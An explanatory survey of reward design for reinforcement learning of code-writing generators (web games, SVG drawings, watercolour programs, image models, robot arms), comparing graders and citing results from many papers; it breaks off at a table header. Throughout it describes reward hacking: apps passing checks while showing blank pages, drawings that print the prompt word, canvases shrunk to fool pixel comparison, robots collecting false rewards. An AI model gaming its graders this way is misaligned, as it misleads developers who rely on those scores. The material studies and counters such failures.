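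The team gave their smaller model extra training on games because these were its weakest type of page, and its game score fell by 12.1 points. They then repeated the training from the same starting point, with the same data and schedule, and changed only the reward. The new reward included a test in which a program operated the page's controls in a browser and recorded whether they responded. This test counted for a quarter of the total weight, and a separate rule dealt with pages that failed outright. This time the game score rose by 5.8 points.

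The larger model's results were more extreme. Its game score on the new scale was 54.6 before this stage of training, 18.8 after training on the old reward and 57.6 after training on the new one. Under the old graders, training on the old reward had lowered the score by only 9.7 points. Of the three versions of the model, the one trained on the old reward scored highest on code exercises and structured lessons, so a developer who looked only at those scores might have thought the training had worked.

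The system that produced these scores also supplied the new reward, so the scores favour the model trained on that reward. People at the company also tested pages by hand and found 25% unusable before the change and 10% after it. The samples were only 24 and 30 pages and used somewhat different prompts, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the old reward damaged games is stronger, because the browser program recorded whether the controls worked.

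Such failures are common even without this kind of training. When the team ran 117,309 interactive pages from an earlier model in a browser, 21.7% crashed on loading, had unresponsive controls or had a similarly basic fault.

### When a screenshot reward is enough to help

A reward based mainly on appearance can still improve function if the generator starts out badly enough. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a 7-billion-weight model to write websites with several pages. A site that failed to build got a reward of 0. For the rest, the formula was:

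reward = appearance score + 0.1 × (no errors) + 0.1 × (correct reasoning format)

GPT-4o scored each site's appearance from 0 to 5, and a site that ran without errors could earn a bonus of at most 0.1. A button with no code behind it doesn't cause an error, so a site with such buttons could still earn the bonus. The team considered having a model click through each site during training, but judged this too expensive and unreliable. They acknowledge that a page that looks perfect may have broken functions.

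When an automated tester clicked buttons, filled in forms and moved between pages, the trained model's success rate was 29.21%, compared with 1.59% for the original model. Much of this gain came from a first stage, in which the model imitated 600 examples by GPT-4.1 and reached 20.08%. Reinforcement learning added the other nine points and raised the share of sites that rendered from 30.69% to 95.89%. The success rate went from about two-thirds of the rendering rate to less than a third of it, so most of the sites that a visitor could now open still failed the tests.

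The automated tester also ran on the same version of GPT-4o that had graded the sites in training. Clicking through a site is a different task from rating its appearance, so the gain is unlikely to come only from a bias shared by the grader and the tester, but using a different model would have made the check more independent.

A model can also exploit a reward that ignores appearance. In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a model rewarded by two automatic checks of its code learned to write apps that passed them but displayed a blank page. One app began with the heading "Crop Rotation Planner" and a few input boxes, then turned into meaningless words. The problem went away when a language model also read the code and judged whether it did the task.

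### Grading a page by using it

Other developers score appearance and behaviour separately. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) grades whether the code runs, how the page looks and how it responds, so that a page cannot score higher by sacrificing function for looks. *WebUIProof* (2026) also combines these three kinds of reward. In that paper, a model rewarded only for passing interaction tests tended to write minimal pages that worked, while one rewarded only for appearance wrote pages that looked better but did not necessarily behave correctly.

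Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, went further by having a model interact with each page during training. Their method, WebCatalyst, mainly uses requests for small games. The model can click, press keys and type for up to eight turns. The grader compares screenshots from before and after each action, then combines its judgements into a score out of 100 for the whole page.

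This reward made the games work better and look worse. The generator had found that it could earn more by simplifying the design and leaving out features, because the grader paid too little attention to what was missing. To prevent this, the team had GPT-5.5 write a reference page for each request and subtracted a penalty if the generator's page looked clearly worse:

reward = (interaction score − visual penalty) / 100

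A page with an interaction score of 80 and a penalty of 15 earns 0.65. Pages get no bonus for looking better than the reference, so extra decoration can't make up for broken controls.

The last addition, action-trace credit, adjusts how strongly training reinforces different parts of the code. GRPO normally gives every token of a page the same advantage. But when an action succeeds, the browser can report which functions ran. If pressing a key makes a character jump, WebCatalyst gives the code for the jump 1.5 times the usual weight on a page with an above-average reward. On a page with a below-average reward, that code gets half the usual weight, so training discourages the working code less. WebCatalyst then rescales the weights to keep the page's average advantage the same.

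The table shows the effect of adding each part in turn. The scores come from a benchmark of small games, where a different model, UI-TARS, operates the pages.

| Training | Appearance | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| Reward from using the page | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| Visual penalty added | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| Action-trace credit added | 87.5 | 63.2 |

The penalty repaired the games' appearance but removed about half the gain in function. Both scores rose once the team added action-trace credit. The first version of the reward had already raised accuracy on a separate benchmark of ordinary websites from 48.8% to 52.2%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage to the games' appearance.

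The appearance score recovered to 82.7 even when the reference pages came from the generator before training, rather than from a stronger model. But several scores declined later in that run, while the run with GPT-5.5's pages stayed fairly stable. The generator's earlier pages set a lower standard, so new pages can lose more of their design before the penalty applies.

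## Vector drawings graded against a checklist

Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) is a format that stores a picture as written instructions, so a language model can draw by writing text. For example, this line draws a red circle:

`<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="20" fill="red"/>`

The numbers give the circle's centre and radius, and a program called a renderer turns the instructions into an image. Designers use SVG for icons and illustrations because the pictures stay sharp at any size and are easy to edit. As with web pages, the generator writes code and the grader looks at the result. But a drawing doesn't have to respond to clicks, so a single image shows nearly everything that matters.

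Drawings are hard for a program to grade because there are countless good drawings of "a lighthouse at night", so it can't compare the generator's attempt with a single correct answer. *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong model to write a separate rubric for every prompt.

### From prompt to reward

The generator was Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model that never sees its own drawings. The prompts came from a collection of simple icons and a collection of more detailed illustrations. For each prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 produced one good drawing, then wrote a six-item rubric for judging other drawings of the same subject. It worked from the prompt alone, without human drawings or ratings. It was instructed not to require particular positions, colours or numbers of parts unless the prompt specified them.

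The grader was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model. Before training, the team had it score each of Claude's drawings against its own rubric and discarded any rubric whose drawing scored below 0.9. About 96% of the 32,000 prompts passed this and other checks. The rubrics for those prompts cost $2,013, or less than seven cents each.

During training, the generator wrote eight drawings for each prompt. The grader received the prompt, the rubric and the rendered image, but not Claude's drawing, and scored each item from 0 to 1. The reward was the weighted average:

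reward = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weights

GRPO then reinforced the drawings that scored above their group's average. The table's criteria and scores for "a lighthouse at night" are invented, but the team used these weights for every prompt.

| Item | Weight | Drawing A | Drawing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject is clear without written labels | 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lamp room, beam and dark sky are visible | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
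| The tower has a smooth, tapering outline | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The tower is well placed, with room for the beam | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| There are no broken outlines or stray marks | 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Colours and line widths suit each other | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Reward** | | **0.69** | **0.52** |

Drawing A's weighted scores add up to 20, and the weights add up to 29, so its reward is 20 / 29. Drawing B is just a grey rectangle with a yellow triangle beside it. Its finish is slightly cleaner because it has so few shapes, but it scores lower than A on almost everything else.

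Splitting the grade into items limits the harm from a single mistake. If the grader overrated one of drawing B's weight-5 items by 0.3, the reward would rise by only 0.05. Splitting helps less when one feature of a drawing misleads the grader on several items.

### Testing graders on 900 drawings

To find out whether rubric scores match human judgement, the team collected drawings for 300 prompts from each of Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. Ten people rated the 900 drawings from 0 to 100. The table shows each automatic score's rank correlation with their ratings, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column, calculated from another statistic in the paper, shows how often the higher-scoring of two drawings for the same prompt was also the one people rated higher, leaving out ties.

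| Score | Rank correlation | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.79 | 88% |
| Aesthetic score | 0.61 | 77% |
| CLIP | 0.55 | 76% |

Ran and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the fact that the aesthetic score and CLIP were calibrated on natural images rather than flat, stylised drawings.

The test somewhat favoured the rubric. The team told the human raters to consider faithfulness to the prompt, composition, rendering and style, which are close to the rubric's criteria. Drawings by three such different models are also probably easier to rank than several drawings by one model.

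This test also used a different grader from the one used in training. GPT-5-mini gave each drawing one overall score, using the same general rubric for every prompt. The high correlation therefore supports using GPT-5-mini to measure the results of training, but it doesn't show how accurately Qwen3-VL-8B graded with the tailored rubrics.

### The same generator with different rewards

The team then trained Qwen3-8B with three different rewards, keeping everything else the same. The first reward combined CLIP, the aesthetic score and HPS, which is based on human preferences between pictures. The second came from the general rubric, and the third from the tailored rubrics. GPT-5-mini supplied the final rubric scores.

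| Training reward | Aesthetic score, icons | CLIP, icons | Rubric score, icons | Tokens per icon | Rubric score, illustrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.424 | 0.266 | 0.395 | 300 | 0.432 |
| CLIP + aesthetic + HPS | 6.210 | 0.232 | 0.262 | 6,300 | 0.464 |
| General rubric | 4.793 | 0.266 | 0.591 | 300 | 0.660 |
| RULER (tailored rubrics) | 4.873 | 0.269 | 0.683 | 700 | 0.693 |

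The combined reward led to severe reward hacking on icons. The generator covered them with dense, overlapping strokes and repeated decorative lines, which made the code about twenty times longer. The aesthetic score rose sharply, while the rubric score fell below where it had been before training.

CLIP fell too, although it was part of the reward, and HPS hardly changed. In a weighted sum, a large gain in one score can offset a loss in another. On icons, the aesthetic score rose by 1.786 and CLIP fell by 0.034. Together, these changes would have lowered the reward only if CLIP's weight had been more than fifty times that of the aesthetic score.

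The damage was less clear on illustrations. The aesthetic score rose even further, to 6.697, but the rubric score also rose slightly. Extra decoration probably harms an icon more than an illustration because an icon has to be simple.

CLIP-style rewards can still be useful by themselves. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model to write SVG, using as the only reward the similarity between the prompt and the picture, measured by SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The model's score rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100 on a test of colours, shapes, positions and counting, graded by a Gemini model. The choice of reward model affected the style, with CLIP leading to plain reds and blues and SigLIP to muted colours. The main problem in the RULER comparison was probably the aesthetic score.

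Training with a general rubric produced over two-thirds of RULER's improvement on icons and nearly nine-tenths on illustrations. Tailoring the rubrics added the rest, even though the final test used the general rubric, which should have favoured the generator trained on it.

RULER's lead over the general rubric on icons may be about 0.07 rather than 0.092, because its rubric score averaged 0.662 over five test runs. When GPT-5.5 instead of Claude wrote the rubrics, the average was 0.646, so the method does not depend on one rubric writer.

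### Writing the word instead of drawing it

Ran and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric. Its five items covered whether the subject was clear, whether the main parts were recognisable, how complex the shapes were, how much internal detail they had, and whether the picture had visible layers. Under the scoring guides, a crude but recognisable drawing was supposed to get no more than 0.6 on most visual items. The rubric had no items for composition, clean finish or style.

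The team added a penalty for readable text that revealed the subject. The generator still learned to write the requested word inside the drawing, much as the image generator in 2023 had learned to write "sixx ttutttas". The rubric score on illustrations was 0.536, compared with 0.693 for RULER.

The weights suggest why the penalty failed. It had a weight of −2, while the other items had a combined weight of 24:

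reward = (Σ (weight × score) − 2 × text score) / 24

A fully readable label therefore lowered the overall score by 2 / 24, or 0.083. Clarity of the subject had a weight of 5, so a label that raised the clarity score from 0.4 to 0.8 added 5 × 0.4 / 24, which is also 0.083. If the label also helped the grader recognise the main parts, the gains exceeded the penalty.

RULER's standard rubric gave credit for clarity only if the picture conveyed the subject without labels, and it counted text shortcuts as a fault in the finish. It had no separate penalty for text. A grader that follows this rubric gives a label no credit for clarity, so a separate penalty would have no gain to cancel.

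Stricter grading doesn't necessarily improve training. A harsher guide that takes 0.2 off every drawing has no effect on GRPO's advantages, just as adding the same bonus to every drawing has none. Stricter grading could even make a shortcut, such as adding a label, more attractive. If a small model's unlabeled drawings all score about 0.3 for clarity, a labeled one may stand out.

The range of qualities a rubric covers matters more, because training doesn't reward the generator for preserving a quality that no item measures. The team tested this by removing pairs of items from RULER's rubric. The score on illustrations fell from 0.693 to 0.580 when they removed the items for shape and composition, to 0.599 when they removed those for finish and style, and to 0.623 when they removed those for the subject and its parts.

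All of these scores are above the strict rubric's 0.536, so the missing style items explain only part of its failure. The weak text penalty and the different wording probably contributed. The final grader was also told to mark down written labels severely, which lowered the score of a generator that used them. Even so, the strict rubric improved on the untrained generator's 0.432.

Other researchers had already encountered this shortcut. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded drawings for their CLIP similarity to the prompt, and the generator used SVG's text command to print the prompt in the picture. They began deleting text commands before rendering and added a vision-language model as another grader. Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any drawing that contained a text command. These bans are simple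 and hard to evade, though a generator could still build letters out of lines. They also rule out legitimate lettering, such as the word on a stop sign.

### Blind comparisons by people

GPT-5-mini did not supply the training reward, but its general rubric covered the same six qualities as the tailored rubrics. A generator that had learned to satisfy the checklist without drawing better might therefore have scored well in the final test too. Comparisons made by people are a more independent check.

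The team compared RULER's drawings with those of five other systems on 150 prompts. Three people split the 750 comparisons, with one person judging each pair. The judges did not know which system had made which drawing. The win rate excludes ties.

| Other system | RULER won | Tie | RULER lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusCoder | 139 | 6 | 5 | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 122 | 14 | 14 | 89.7% |
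| OmniSVG | 93 | 11 | 46 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84 | 23 | 43 | 66.1% |
| VectorFusion | 73 | 13 | 64 | 53.3% |

The comparison with the untrained Qwen3-8B is the most informative because it measures the effect of training. If only one of two drawings rendered, it won automatically. About 8% of the untrained model's drawings failed to render in the main test, or about 12 in 150, which is far too few to explain 122 wins against 14 losses. The result against JanusCoder is less impressive because nearly a third of JanusCoder's drawings failed to render.

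People were split 73 to 64 between RULER and VectorFusion, a system that gradually adjusts each drawing with the help of an image generator. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. Yet GPT-5-mini scored RULER clearly higher, 0.683 to 0.510 on icons and 0.693 to 0.611 on illustrations. The rubric score may therefore exaggerate RULER's advantage over a system that did not train on rubrics. RULER is much faster, however, because it writes a drawing in one pass, while VectorFusion took an average of 72 minutes.

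The rubric scores for Qwen3-32B are also hard to interpret. Its icon score was 0.681 in the main test, almost equal to RULER's, but averaged 0.566 over five later runs. That difference is far larger than the variation between those runs.

The human study gives good evidence that RULER improved the drawings. But it didn't include generators trained on the other rewards, so the claim that tailored rubrics work better than a general one still depends on GPT-5-mini.

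### When there is a target picture

Grading is easier when the task is to reproduce an existing picture as SVG. Rodriguez and colleagues mainly studied this task, where a program can compare the rendered drawing with the original. One part of their reward measured the difference between the two pictures' pixels, after adjusting both to the same scale of brightness and contrast:

pixel reward = 1 − average squared difference

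An exact copy earned 1, and the program set any reward below −1 to −1. Another part of the reward used an image model to compare the pictures' overall content, and a third discouraged long code. The team first trained a 7-billion-weight model to imitate existing SVG code, then used reinforcement learning, which lowered the model's pixel error on a set of difficult pictures from 8.60 to 4.01.

With a target picture, a grader doesn't need to decide what the drawing should look like. The generator also no longer benefits from writing the prompt in the drawing, because the added words make it less like the target. But the program that measures similarity can still have loopholes. An early version rendered each drawing at the size given in its SVG code and shrank the target to match. The generator began to specify a canvas of one unit by one unit, which removed almost all the detail from both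 pictures, so they looked alike and the reward was high. The team fixed this by always rendering at the target's original size.

The reward for short code caused another failure:

length reward = 1 − (excess tokens / reference length)²

The excess is the number of tokens beyond half the length of the reference code. If the reference has 1,000 tokens, a drawing of the same length earns 0.75 and a drawing with 500 tokens earns 1. An even shorter drawing also earns 1, so the formula rewards cutting length but doesn't penalize cutting too much. In some cases the drawings kept shrinking until the generator's output became unusable. The team solved this by giving length little weight at first and raising the weight gradually. Leaving length out of the reward can cause the opposite problem. *RefineSVG* (2026), which also uses target pictures, includes a reward for efficient code because the generator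 tended to pile up redundant shapes.

Similarity to a target is also an imperfect measure of quality. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight model on a separate set of icons, reinforcement learning had increased the pixel error from 6.16 to 7.38 but improved a similarity score based on an image model from 85.22 to 90.04. Many of the icons consist of thin black lines, and a small shift in such a line changes many pixels without making the icon look much worse.

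In a diagram, a small change in pixels can be a serious mistake. If an arrow points to the wrong box, the picture looks almost the same but means something different. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore used a rubric even though they had a target for every diagram. Gemini 3 Flash scored each copy on whether it had the right elements, layout, connections and details, and the reward was the average of the four scores.

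With this reward, the Gemini-trained generator scored 85.0 out of 100 when GPT-5.2 did the final grading. Adding a pixel-based reward lowered the score to 82.8, and rewarding only similarity, as measured by an image model, gave 81.9. A generator trained on GPT-5.2's own rubric scores reached 83.1, so the Gemini-trained generator's lead probably did not come only from learning what one grader scores highly.

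He and colleagues also had people compare seven systems' copies of 198 diagrams from highly cited papers, with the originals shown alongside. The raters placed the trained generator above its version from before reinforcement learning. Their ranking matched the automatic graders' except that two neighbouring systems, the trained generator and Claude Sonnet 4.6, swapped places.

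## Painting programs graded by comparison with reference pictures

A rubric describes good work in words, which is hard to do for a watercolour. A developer can instead give the grader some reference paintings and ask whether a new painting is better than those. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026), a practitioner's account rather than a controlled study, describes a project that tried both approaches. Surya Narreddi, a designer, worked with Cameron Franz and Alex Wang to train Qwen 3.5, an open language model with 35 billion weights, to write programs that paint flowers.

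The model received a prompt such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour" and wrote JavaScript code using p5.brush, a library that imitates paint bleeding past the edges of a shape. A browser ran the code to produce a picture, other models graded it, and GRPO adjusted the first model's weights.

### Nine signals and one flat flower

The first reward combined nine signals. The table shows their weights, along with those of the reward that later replaced it.

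| Signal | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 0.05 | 0.05 (one check for both) |
| The code uses p5.brush | 0.05 | – |
| Code length | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| HPSv3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.08 | – |
| Recognisable subject | 0.10 | – |
| Aesthetics | 0.15 | – |
| Technique | 0.08 | – |
| Depth | 0.07 | – |
| Comparison with reference paintings | – | 0.60 |

*HPSv3* (2025) is a newer version of the human preference score, trained on a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons between pictures. GPT-5.4 and Gemini judged how well the pictures matched the prompt.

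The reward levelled off near 0.65, and every picture showed a similar flat flower with five rounded petals, like clip art. The team then examined each signal separately and found that the scores for prompt match, recognisability, aesthetics, technique and depth correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95. They were in effect one opinion counted five times, with a total weight of 0.48.

If all five scores are 0.2 too high for a flat flower, the reward rises by 0.096. HPSv3 has a weight of 0.10, so its score would have to fall by 0.96 to cancel the error. Narreddi found that HPSv3 was the only signal that still varied much between pictures, but it had little influence.

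The score for code length made up about a third of the reward and stopped varying by step 30. From then on it had no effect on training, though it still raised the total reward. Code that ran, used the library and got full marks for length would have earned 0.42 before any model graded the picture.

### Nine graders worth two

Five perfect graders would also agree with one another, so high correlations between scores don't prove that the graders were wrong. A panel's accuracy depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. Kohli used this formula:

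effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. On two other datasets, the best single grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

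Adding more graders of the same kind doesn't help much, because with a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added less than a new family did. Asking one model separately about technique and depth is therefore likely to provide only a weak second opinion.

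Shared errors are also hard to notice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error common to all the graders shifts their average without making them disagree. A developer who checks only the disputed cases will miss it.

### Two reference paintings

For the second reward, Narreddi rated 1,664 generated images by hand as "love", "okay" or "nope". The resulting pool had 581 reference paintings, 117 of them rated "love". Nobody had to label pictures during training, but Narreddi's taste now determined most of the reward.

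For each new painting, the program picked two references at random and a model chose the better watercolour in each comparison. The full formula was:

reward = 0.05 × code check + 0.05 × length check + 0.30 × HPSv3 + 0.60 × share of comparisons won

A painting that passes both checks, scores 0.5 on HPSv3 and wins one of its two comparisons gets 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55. Winning both would raise the total to 0.85, and losing both would lower it to 0.25. A single comparison therefore counts for as much as the whole range of HPSv3. Since each painting had its own references, one with easier references could also score higher than a better painting from the same group.

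With the same starting model and training data, the new run reached the old plateau three times faster and then kept improving. The code shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. Narreddi concludes the model learned that good compositions didn't need long code. But the team had also cut the weight on length, tripled the weight on HPSv3 and removed the redundant graders, so we can't tell how much the comparisons contributed.

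"Three times faster" is also hard to interpret, because a score of 0.65 means different things under the two formulas. Under the first, a flat flower could reach 0.65 with 0.42 for its code, 0.05 from an HPSv3 score of 0.5, and 0.18 from the other five graders if they averaged 0.375. Under the second, the same flower would get 0.25, 0.55 or 0.85, depending on its comparisons. A better test would have been to have people compare pictures from both runs without knowing which run each came from.

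### The same recipe with different weights

The team did not publish its code, but an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, rebuilt the method from the description. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) first describes three changes to the reward that left the training curve flat. The cause turned out to be the training settings, including a learning rate that was too low, so a plateau doesn't always mean that the reward is at fault.

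The engineer then trained the model with three sets of weights, using a new pool of 178 hand-rated paintings made by models. The grader compared each painting with four references, judging each pair in both orders. The table compares the average scores in the first and last thirds of each run.

| Weights (comparisons / HPSv3) | Steps | Reward | Comparison score | HPSv3 | Canvas covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
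| 0 / 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 → 0.71 | – | 0.57 → 0.71 | 11% → 14% |
| 0.30 / 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 → 0.82 | 0.43 → 0.83 | 0.63 → 0.82 | 13% → 30% |
| 0.60 / 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.36 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.77 | 11% → 23% |

In the run without comparisons, bad paintings became rarer but good ones hardly improved. According to the notes published with that model, HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*, almost all of the gain came from fewer failures. In the other two runs, the good paintings improved as well, but those runs were nearly twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.

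The final rewards of the last two runs, 0.82 and 0.72, can't be used to rank them because they come from different formulas, as HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led* warns. The separate scores are easier to compare. According to HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-led*, the run with the lower weight on comparisons ended with a higher comparison score, 0.83 against 0.70. It also scored higher on HPSv3, so its total would have been higher under either formula. Yet the engineer found the other run's paintings the most varied and artistically interesting, although the reference pool was supposed to represent the engineer's own taste. There was only one run per formula and no test of whether the grader gives the same answer twice, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

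The paintings within each run still looked alike. The engineer attributes this to the reference pictures, which all showed hibiscus flowers, and expects that more varied paintings would require more varied references.

The choice of references also affected the reward curve. The average reward was half a point lower at step 12 than at step 11, mainly because the references drawn for step 12 were the hardest of the run. The paintings from the two steps looked about equally good. Hard references had little effect on the advantages, because all eight paintings in a step were compared with the same four references and their scores fell together.

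References can also be too hard to beat. If every painting loses every comparison, the comparison scores are all 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The engineer drew half the references from the "okay" paintings so that even a weak model would sometimes win.

### How small differences become large updates

*Pref-GRPO* compares a generator's pictures with one another, so it needs no reference pictures. The method is meant to prevent the "illusory advantage", which arises because the size of GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the standard deviation.

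Suppose a grader gives four pictures 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and gives four nearly identical pictures 0.503, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.497. The standard deviations are 0.224 and 0.00224. Dividing each score's difference from its group's mean by the group's standard deviation gives both groups advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so differences of 0.002 in the second group have the same effect as differences of 0.2 in the first.

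Win rates would give the same advantages here, because the scores in each group are evenly spaced. But if seven pictures in a group of eight get equal scores and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets a score-based advantage of +2.65, however small the gap. If win rates rank the eight pictures strictly, the top one gets +1.53. Using win rates therefore limits the reinforcement for a picture that stands out because it exploits the grader.

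*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of text when the reward was noisy. The Hugging Face engineer also left it out, but for the opposite reason, because when one painting failed the code check, its low reward increased the standard deviation and shrank the advantages of all the others.

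### Scores and comparisons under controlled conditions

Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with several rewards on the same 5,000 prompts. One reward came from UnifiedReward, which scores single pictures, and *Pref-GRPO* used a related model that compares two pictures. As a control, they also trained the generator on UnifiedReward's scores converted into win rates. The table shows results on two tests of how well pictures match their prompts.

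| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons (*Pref-GRPO*) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

*Pref-GRPO* beat training on UnifiedReward's scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. Converting those scores into win rates added only 0.70 of those points, and switching to a grader that compares pictures directly added the other 5.14. On GenEval, the conversion to win rates accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

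The researchers nevertheless say the switch to relative rewards was key to stabilising training because it greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, though they base this largely on sample pictures. The conversion is still attractive because it needs no extra calls to the grader, whereas direct comparisons raised the grading time from 3 to 7 seconds per step for groups of eight.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the pictures for UniGenBench by checking specific details in each one. On a sample of these checks, it agreed with the majority of five people 83% of the time. *Pref-GRPO* also did best on three quality scores not used as training rewards. These are reasonable independent tests, though people did not compare the finished pictures.

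The method also worked well despite random mistakes. When the team reversed 10% of the comparison results at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. A consistent preference for a certain style in the comparisons would probably do more harm.

When two attempts are almost equally good, comparing them may be no more reliable than scoring them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested language models on simulated landings and found that scoring, ranking and direct comparison were all close to chance in such cases.

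A fairer test of the format would use the same grader throughout, as *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did when training a small language model to write research reports. After one pass through the training data, the model scored 38.6 when its reward was a single absolute score, 42.8 when it was separate scores for each rubric item, and 46.3 when it was win rates from comparing every pair.

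After the second pass, the model scored 50.6 with win rates and 50.7 with another method based on absolute scores. That method standardises each rubric score separately before combining them, which keeps an item with large variation from dominating the result. So how a program combines absolute scores can matter as much as whether it uses them.

The researchers' own method did best, at 55.1. It runs repeated tournaments among a prompt's rollouts and awards points for each win. But the results varied erratically with the number of tournaments. One version scored 47.8 with three tournaments per prompt and 55.0 with four, so differences of a few points may be chance. The model that graded the rollouts in training also gave the final scores, so some of the improvement may be adaptation to how that model grades.

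Yang and colleagues also point out that a relative reward can't show whether training is working. If every rollout is compared with every other and there are no ties, the average win rate is always one half, even if the whole group gets better or worse. Fixed references avoid this problem because an improving generator can win more often against them.

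## Robots rewarded by a model that watches video

Unlike the quality of a hibiscus painting, a robot's success at putting a nut on a peg can be checked in a simulator, which stores the position of every object. Researchers can then compare the grader's verdict on each attempt with the true outcome and count the mistakes. This is much harder with a physical robot, because researchers often have to infer success from imperfect sensors, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour.

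*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms with a VLM as the only source of reward. The generator is the program that controls the arm. The grader, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives a few frames of video and an instruction such as "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg". It outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't.

### Rising rewards without success

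In the team's first experiment, on the nut task, the grader judged the video after every step. The rewards rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs with different random seeds. The grader often returned 1 too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the robot learned to collect these false rewards.

Grading every step gave the robot many chances to earn a false reward in a single attempt. The team did this to make the problem easier to see, and used one grade per attempt in the later experiments.

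### Why false positives dominate early training

A grader can be right most of the time and still give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts early in training and succeeds in 10. If the grader accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, it rewards 9 successes and 99 failures:

share of rewards that go to failures = 99 / (99 + 9) ≈ 92%

If the robot succeeded half the time, the same grader would give only 10% of its rewards to failures. But the robot has to learn from the early rewards to reach that success rate.

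If the VLM's mistakes were random, successes would still earn more than failures on average, 0.9 compared with 0.1. But a VLM's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. The 99 accepted failures might all be attempts in which the arm holds the nut in front of the peg. The robot would then earn the full reward every time it held the nut there, which is much easier than finishing the task.

False negatives usually do less harm. A grader that rejected half the successes and every failure would reward only 5 of 1,000 attempts, but all 5 rewards would be correct. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) added mistakes to a correct reward and found that performance fell sharply as false positives increased, while false negatives did much less damage. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in games, but notes that success in those games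 was very rare, which may exaggerate the effect.

### Rewriting the grading instruction

Demo2Reward, a remedy from Gumbsch and colleagues, searches for a better instruction for the grader before the robot starts training, without changing the grader's weights. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations of the task, with a label at each step that says whether the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning, with one clip ending at each step, so three demonstrations of 100 steps make 300 clips. Clips that end before the task is complete serve as examples of failure.

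The search resembles the one that produced ArtifactReward's question. In each round, a second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the grader misjudged, then writes a new instruction. The program keeps it if it improves this score on the clips:

score = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the grader rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The program repeats this process 100 times.

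The small weight of 0.01 on accepting finished clips makes avoiding false positives the priority, but it also lets a useless instruction outscore a useful one. An instruction that makes the grader reject everything scores 1.00. An instruction that makes it accept every finished clip and only 2% of unfinished ones scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, although a robot could learn far more from it. Once the search finds an instruction that never gives a reward, it rarely moves on to a better one.

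The team therefore runs the search ten times from different random starts, using two VLMs to write instructions, and picks the instruction with the highest score. If any run finds an instruction that rejects every unfinished clip and accepts even a few finished ones, that instruction scores above 1.00 and the team picks it.

| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
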